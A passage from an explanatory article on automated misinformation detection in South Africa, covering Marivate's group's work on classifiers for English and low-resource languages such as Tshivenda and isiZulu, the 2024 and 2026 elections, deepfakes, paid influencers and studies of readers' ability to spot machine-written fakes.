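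Training used 646 of the 719 local items, which left only about 73 for testing, so one item is worth more than a percentage point. The text-and-image classifier's one-point lead over BERT is therefore meaningless, but a gain of 24 points is too large to be luck. The gain also held up when the researchers repeated the experiment on five random splits, where BERT's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

When trained only on Reddit posts and tested on Real411, the text-and-image classifier had the lowest score of the five, ten points below BERT. On Reddit posts it had scored 0.88 to BERT's 0.86, so its score also fell further. These results contradict the abstract's claim that the classifier "retains significantly more knowledge" across settings than classifiers that use only text or only images. De Jager and colleagues note that many Real411 images are screenshots of posts, which may be why the images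 added so little.

The claim reappears in *Multimodal misinformation detection in the South African social media environment*, the 2024 master's dissertation on the same classifier. Its abstract also gives an average improvement of 29% from local samples. In the 2023 paper, 29 points is the average gain for the two best classifiers, and the average for all five is about 15 points.

As in 2021, the training and test data differed in more than country. The classifiers were trained on Reddit but tested on content from other platforms, with a different mix of misinformation. Fakeddit covers satire, doctored images and three other types, but has no category for wholly fabricated content or for genuine content with a false context. A South African WhatsApp rumour could easily be either. A classifier trained on American WhatsApp messages might have done much better than one trained on Reddit.

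A random split may also make local training look more effective than it is. If several people reported versions of the same rumour, some versions could have ended up in the training data and others in the test data. Training on older complaints and testing on newer ones would show whether the classifier can handle rumours it has never seen, which is what a service like Real411 would need.

The experiment also provides little evidence about code-switching, one of the original explanations for poor transfer, because Real411's items are mostly in English. De Jager and colleagues acknowledge that the country's other languages may affect detection.

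## African languages, elections and Marivate's wider arguments, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2023 Marivate's students had moved beyond English news websites. Data Science for Social Impact's *Combating Online Misinformation* (2023) describes student projects on YouTube captions, images and claims about Covid-19. Marivate advised these projects with Seani Rananga, a computer scientist in his group. Another project dealt with Tshivenda, a language spoken mainly in the far north of South Africa.

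Tshivenda is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text and few labelled datasets, regardless of how many people speak it. A classifier trained on English does not work reliably on Tshivenda posts, so researchers must first collect and label Tshivenda examples.

### Two studies of Tshivenda

Two papers on the subject appeared at the same African conference in May 2024. Both have five authors, with Rananga second and Marivate last.

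Mukwevho, Rananga and colleagues (2024), in *Building a dataset for misinformation detection in the low-resource language*, created a dataset of Tshivenda news and tried three methods on Tshivenda posts. One was an LSTM, as in the 2021 study. Another was a conditional random field, an older method that labels the items in a sequence and takes neighbouring labels into account. The third was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified LSTM that weighs old memory against new content with one number, z, instead of two:

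new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new content

A GRU therefore has fewer numbers to learn, which helps when there is little training data. Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer (2024) report in their survey of the field, *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages*, that the GRU did best on Tshivenda.

The labels may be a weakness. In their abstract, Mukwevho and colleagues describe the three methods as a way "to collect and annotate social media content". If a model labelled some of the posts and the researchers then tested models on those labels, a high score would mainly show that the models agree with each other. Labels from Tshivenda speakers who had checked the claims would avoid this problem.

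In *Investigating the effectiveness of detecting misinformation on social media using Tshivenda language*, Malange, Rananga and colleagues (2024) trained and tested an LSTM on a Tshivenda dataset and on an English one to see how much the language matters. Neither paper's abstract gives scores. As with the tests between countries, a gap between the two languages would be hard to interpret because the datasets may also differ in size, topic and label quality.

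Marivate and Rananga also helped to measure how rare such work is. Rananga, Modupe and colleagues (2024) selected 31 papers from 2019 to 2024 for *Misinformation detection* and found that English datasets were the most used, at 67%. At most three of the papers (less than 10%) dealt with low-resource languages.

That is a small sample, but Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a larger one. Of the papers on misinformation detection from 2016 to 2023, 83% dealt with a single high-resource language. They count only seven languages as high-resource, so even Dutch and Danish are in the neglected group. Their list of 34 public datasets omits the Tshivenda dataset and names only two languages from sub-Saharan Africa, Amharic and Swahili, though a few of the datasets cover dozens of languages that the list doesn't name.

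### isiZulu, Sepedi and the trouble with translation

Rananga's own doctorate, at North-West University, covered English, isiZulu and Sepedi and used Covid-19 misinformation as the test case. The university's account of it does not mention Marivate. Marivate's documented connection is that Rananga is a senior member of his research group, according to Data Science for Social Impact's *Seani Rananga*, and a frequent co-author.

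isiZulu is awkward for methods that count words. It packs subject, object and tense into the verb, so "I love you" is one word, *ngiyakuthanda*, and "they love you" is another, *bayakuthanda*. The logistic regression of 2021 would treat these as two unrelated words and would need examples of each. Sepedi writes the same elements separately (*ke a go rata*). Newer language models split long words into pieces, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove the need for isiZulu text to learn from.

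Rananga made up for the shortage of labelled posts with machine translation, human review and synthetic examples, according to CADE's *South African study develops AI system for multilingual misinformation detection*. The system could detect misinformation in all three languages, but its performance depended on the language and the translation method. North-West University's *PhD study develops AI to detect misinformation in South African languages* also stresses translation quality.

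Suppose an English post labelled "misinformation" says that a vaccine does not protect people, and the translation loses the "not". The isiZulu copy is now true but keeps the label, and the classifier learns from it. Smaller errors matter too, since a literal translation can turn sarcasm into a plain statement. Wang and colleagues warn that automatic translation often fails to preserve such nuances.

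Translated test data would cause a further problem, because a classifier that does well on translated English posts may still fail on what isiZulu speakers actually write, with slang and English mixed in. CADE lists idioms, sarcasm and code-switching among the remaining difficulties and describes the system as a research prototype. Marivate's group is separately studying how AI models understand idioms and proverbs in isiZulu and Tshivenda, according to Qazini's 2026 profile, *Vukosi Marivate Is Giving African Languages a Voice in the AI Revolution*.

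More data may not be enough for mixed-language posts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of misinformation in posts that mix Swahili and English, where a system built on BERT reached an F1 of only 0.62. Its dataset had 29,510 items, about forty times as many as the Real411 dataset on which BERT scored 0.87. The two scores come from different tasks, so the gap can't all be due to code-switching, but it is a reason not to expect the Real411 result to hold for mixed-language posts.

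### What Marivate argued before the 2024 election

On 19 March 2024, ten weeks before South Africa's national election, Marivate spoke at a press briefing that his university held with the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body. Two months later he and Rananga were among the five authors of an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Katinka de Wet, Thurgood and colleagues (2024), in *South Africa's pivotal 2024 election*. (Katinka de Wet, of the University of the Free State, is not the Harm de Wet of the 2021 study.)

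Marivate's complaint about moderation follows directly from the language research. He said at the briefing that most automated moderation tools work only for English, while people also spread false information in local languages. Katinka de Wet and colleagues add that a single post may mix two or even three languages. They call for a large labelled collection covering all eleven of South Africa's official spoken languages, but acknowledge that it would be difficult to build. The Tshivenda studies and Rananga's doctorate support that view, since each project covered only one or two languages.

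His other main complaint was about data, because social media platforms such as X had cut researchers' access to posts. University of Pretoria's *UP partners with CSIR to caution against online disinformation during elections* quotes Marivate calling this "the major current challenge". Research Professional News' *Researchers say they need better access to social media data* reports his argument that researchers cannot build monitoring tools for African languages without South African data. Eleven South African research groups supported an appeal to X, Facebook and TikTok for better access, according to Polity's *Elections will reveal SA's exposure to digital influence as a service* (2024).

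Researchers still had some access to platform data. The Institute for Security Studies, one of the eleven groups, later analysed 1.2 million documents from X and more than 177,000 from Facebook for a study of the same election. But more data sharing by platforms could not solve the problem for WhatsApp, the country's most popular messaging service, because it encrypts messages so that the company itself can't read them. Researchers depend on users who pass them on.

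This is one reason Marivate wanted people as well as programs. He told reporters that the country needed something like an information centre, with staff who check claims before an election and coordinate between platforms. SABC's *Tech, human capacity essential to fighting misinformation in polls* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI systems "are just a helping tool" for such work. He also wanted public education, and he pointed to Real411 as a way to report disinformation.

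That modest role for the technology he builds seems right, given the scores. At the 67% precision of the worked example at the start, a third of the posts a classifier flagged would be genuine. That is acceptable if a person checks each post before anyone acts on it, but a platform that deleted them automatically would remove a lot of true information. However, Marivate acknowledged that the resourcing is "not small", and the centre would need staff who read Tshivenda and isiZulu as well as English.

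### Deepfakes and paid influencers

AI-made fakes circulated before South Africa's 2024 election, and many people expected them to disrupt it. In March, former president Jacob Zuma's daughter posted a fake video in which Donald Trump appeared to urge South Africans to vote for her father's new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK). Another fake used the voice of the rapper Eminem to support the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF). Katinka de Wet and colleagues thought deepfakes were unlikely to decide the vote, because most were still easy to debunk and voters don't readily change their views. They worried more that a few poorly made fakes would make people trust real news less.

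They seem to have been right. Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections*, identified only a few AI-made fakes and concluded that the fakes had no significant impact. Their count is probably too low, since nobody can search private WhatsApp groups, but a fake that changed many votes would presumably have surfaced. Trust in the news media had fallen from 61% in 2022 to 57%, still far above the global average of 40%.

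Van Damme and colleagues also cite Gagiano and Marivate for the claim that South African disinformation has a highly exaggerated emotional tone. Their policy paper does not mention the unequal article lengths that make this finding doubtful.

Paid influencers were a bigger problem in 2024 than deepfakes. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks* describes a year-long study that found coordinated campaigns against the electoral commission and other institutions. The loudest communities on X and Facebook belonged to MK and the EFF, which won only about 15% and 10% of the vote. Both parties appear to have benefited from paid influencers. One influencer said that Russian agents had paid him up to R50 for each post he liked, but the institute could not verify this.

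A website classifier can't detect paid influencer campaigns. An influencer's post may be accurate, or pure opinion, and still mislead people about how many others share the view. The evidence of deception is in the payments and the pattern of activity, for example when dozens of accounts push the same hashtag within minutes. Investigators therefore need to know who posted what and when, which they can't learn from the text of a single post.

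Marivate had made a similar point at the March briefing, where he warned that influencers frame topics to serve their own agendas and said this had already happened in the 2021 municipal elections. So the influencer research is an argument against relying on the 2021 classifiers, but it supports his case for access to platform data.

### Teaching readers to spot fakes

The CSIR put more emphasis on the public's role. Zubeida Dawood, who led its cybersecurity research group, said at the briefing that voters must learn "to discern fact from fake news", and that closing the gap in digital literacy between rich and poor was essential. Veerasamy and Badenhorst, also from the CSIR, argue in *The Informed Fake News Advisor (IFNA)* that detection needs more than computation, because false stories also depend on social interactions and human judgement. The CSIR is still pursuing automatic detection,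 and Dawood announced a joint project with the University of Pretoria to detect fake news during elections.

Literacy training has the advantage of working in any language and inside private WhatsApp groups. But one of Dawood's tips for readers was to check for spelling and grammatical errors. A reader who follows this tip may wrongly distrust honest people whose first language is not English, a mistake the 2021 classifiers could also make. The tip also fails against text generated by language models, which rarely make spelling mistakes.

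Readers did badly against such text in the 2025 experiment by Schlippe and colleagues, where GPT-4o's fakes seemed slightly more credible than the true articles. The 56 South Africans were better than the other 33 participants at recognising true news and worse at recognising fakes. Schlippe and colleagues measured this by how far each rating was from the ideal, which is 5 for a true article and 1 for a fake. Converting these distances back into average ratings gives a simpler picture:

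| Participants | Fake articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| South African | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| From other countries | 3.19 | 2.92 |

The South Africans gave both true and fake articles higher ratings than the other participants did. This put them closer to the ideal rating on true articles and further from it on fakes, but neither group could tell the two apart. A participant who answered 3 every time would have been 2 points from the ideal on average, slightly closer than the South Africans (2.04) and the others (2.13).

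Knowing the country did not help much either. The South Africans reported relying on personal knowledge of the topic for 15.5% of both their right and wrong answers. Checking other news sources was a little more useful: they reported it for 14.5% of right answers and 12.9% of wrong ones. All the articles were in English, so the experiment did not test how people would judge a fake article in isiZulu.

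In a survey by the electoral commission, the share of respondents who felt confident about recognising fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26. Given these results, the fall may be less worrying than allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) suggests, because lower confidence is more accurate if people cannot recognise well-written fakes. The survey's more worrying finding is that only 18% regularly verify election information before they like or share it.

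### What fluent machine text means for detectors

Schlippe and colleagues tested people, but their articles also pose a problem for classifiers that depend on style. In the one pair they print, the true article says that a police commissioner "dropped a bombshell", while GPT-4o's fake version uses the less exaggerated phrase "controversial claims". The true articles were also slightly easier to read, with an average score of 33.7 against 31.4 (higher is easier). De Wet and Marivate had seen their classifiers mistake simply written real articles for fakes, and a classifier with that tendency would be more likely to label the true articles here as fake. Twenty articles are too few to establish a rule, and the fakes were still more negative in tone, so some stylistic evidence remained.

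A classifier could instead learn to recognise machine-written text. That would catch some fake news sites, but it would also flag honest publishers who use AI to edit or translate, and it would miss falsehoods that people write themselves.

The alternative is to check what an article claims. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfrIFact*, built a dataset for this in English and ten African languages, including isiZulu. Marivate is not among the authors. The task has three steps:

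1. Search a large collection for documents related to a claim.
2. Pick out the sentences that support or contradict it.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

The dataset has more than 18,000 claims, each labelled by three annotators. Writing style should be of little help in identifying the false claims, because they can be as well written as the true ones. The language models that Azime and colleagues tested were not yet reliable in African languages. Giving a model a few worked examples improved performance by up to 43%, and training it on the task raised accuracy by up to a further 26%. These gains suggest that labelled examples in local languages are still valuable now that large language models exist, as Marivate has argued since 2021.

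Evidence-checking also needs documents that cover the claim. The dataset draws on health information, Wikipedia and older news, which would probably not cover a rumour that a polling station in one township has closed.

### The local elections of November 2026

The electoral commission expected rumours of this kind before the local elections of 4 November 2026. Its chairperson, Mosotho Moepya, warned of a shift from national disinformation to "ward-specific deceptions" made with generative AI. Tom Gshlain of the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, which monitors social media, said that making anyone appear to say anything can cost less than a mobile data bundle. He was speaking at a CSIR event in October, where the council also appealed for partners to help it fight misinformation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*).

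A new code that the commission published in September requires parties and candidates to label AI-generated content, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). They must also correct false information and report online disinformation to Real411 within 36 hours of becoming aware of it. People still make the decisions at Real411. A committee checks whether a complaint is within its remit, a smaller group decides what to do, and anyone who disagrees can appeal, as SAnews' *LGE 2026* (2026) explains. This resembles the combination of a reporting service and human review that Marivate recommended in 2024.

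Real411 had registered only 34 complaints, according to ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026), published the day after the vote. These included complaints about hate speech, harassment and incitement as well as misinformation. Based on the article's percentages, 20 complaints were about X, eight about TikTok and three each about Facebook and WhatsApp.

Only three complaints concerned WhatsApp, probably more because members of private groups rarely report each other than because there was little disinformation. Van Damme and colleagues put WhatsApp use at 96% of South Africans, and its community groups have become a main place for discussing ward politics. Real411 can only review what people send in, so neither its committee nor a classifier trained on its complaints will learn much about the rumours in these groups.
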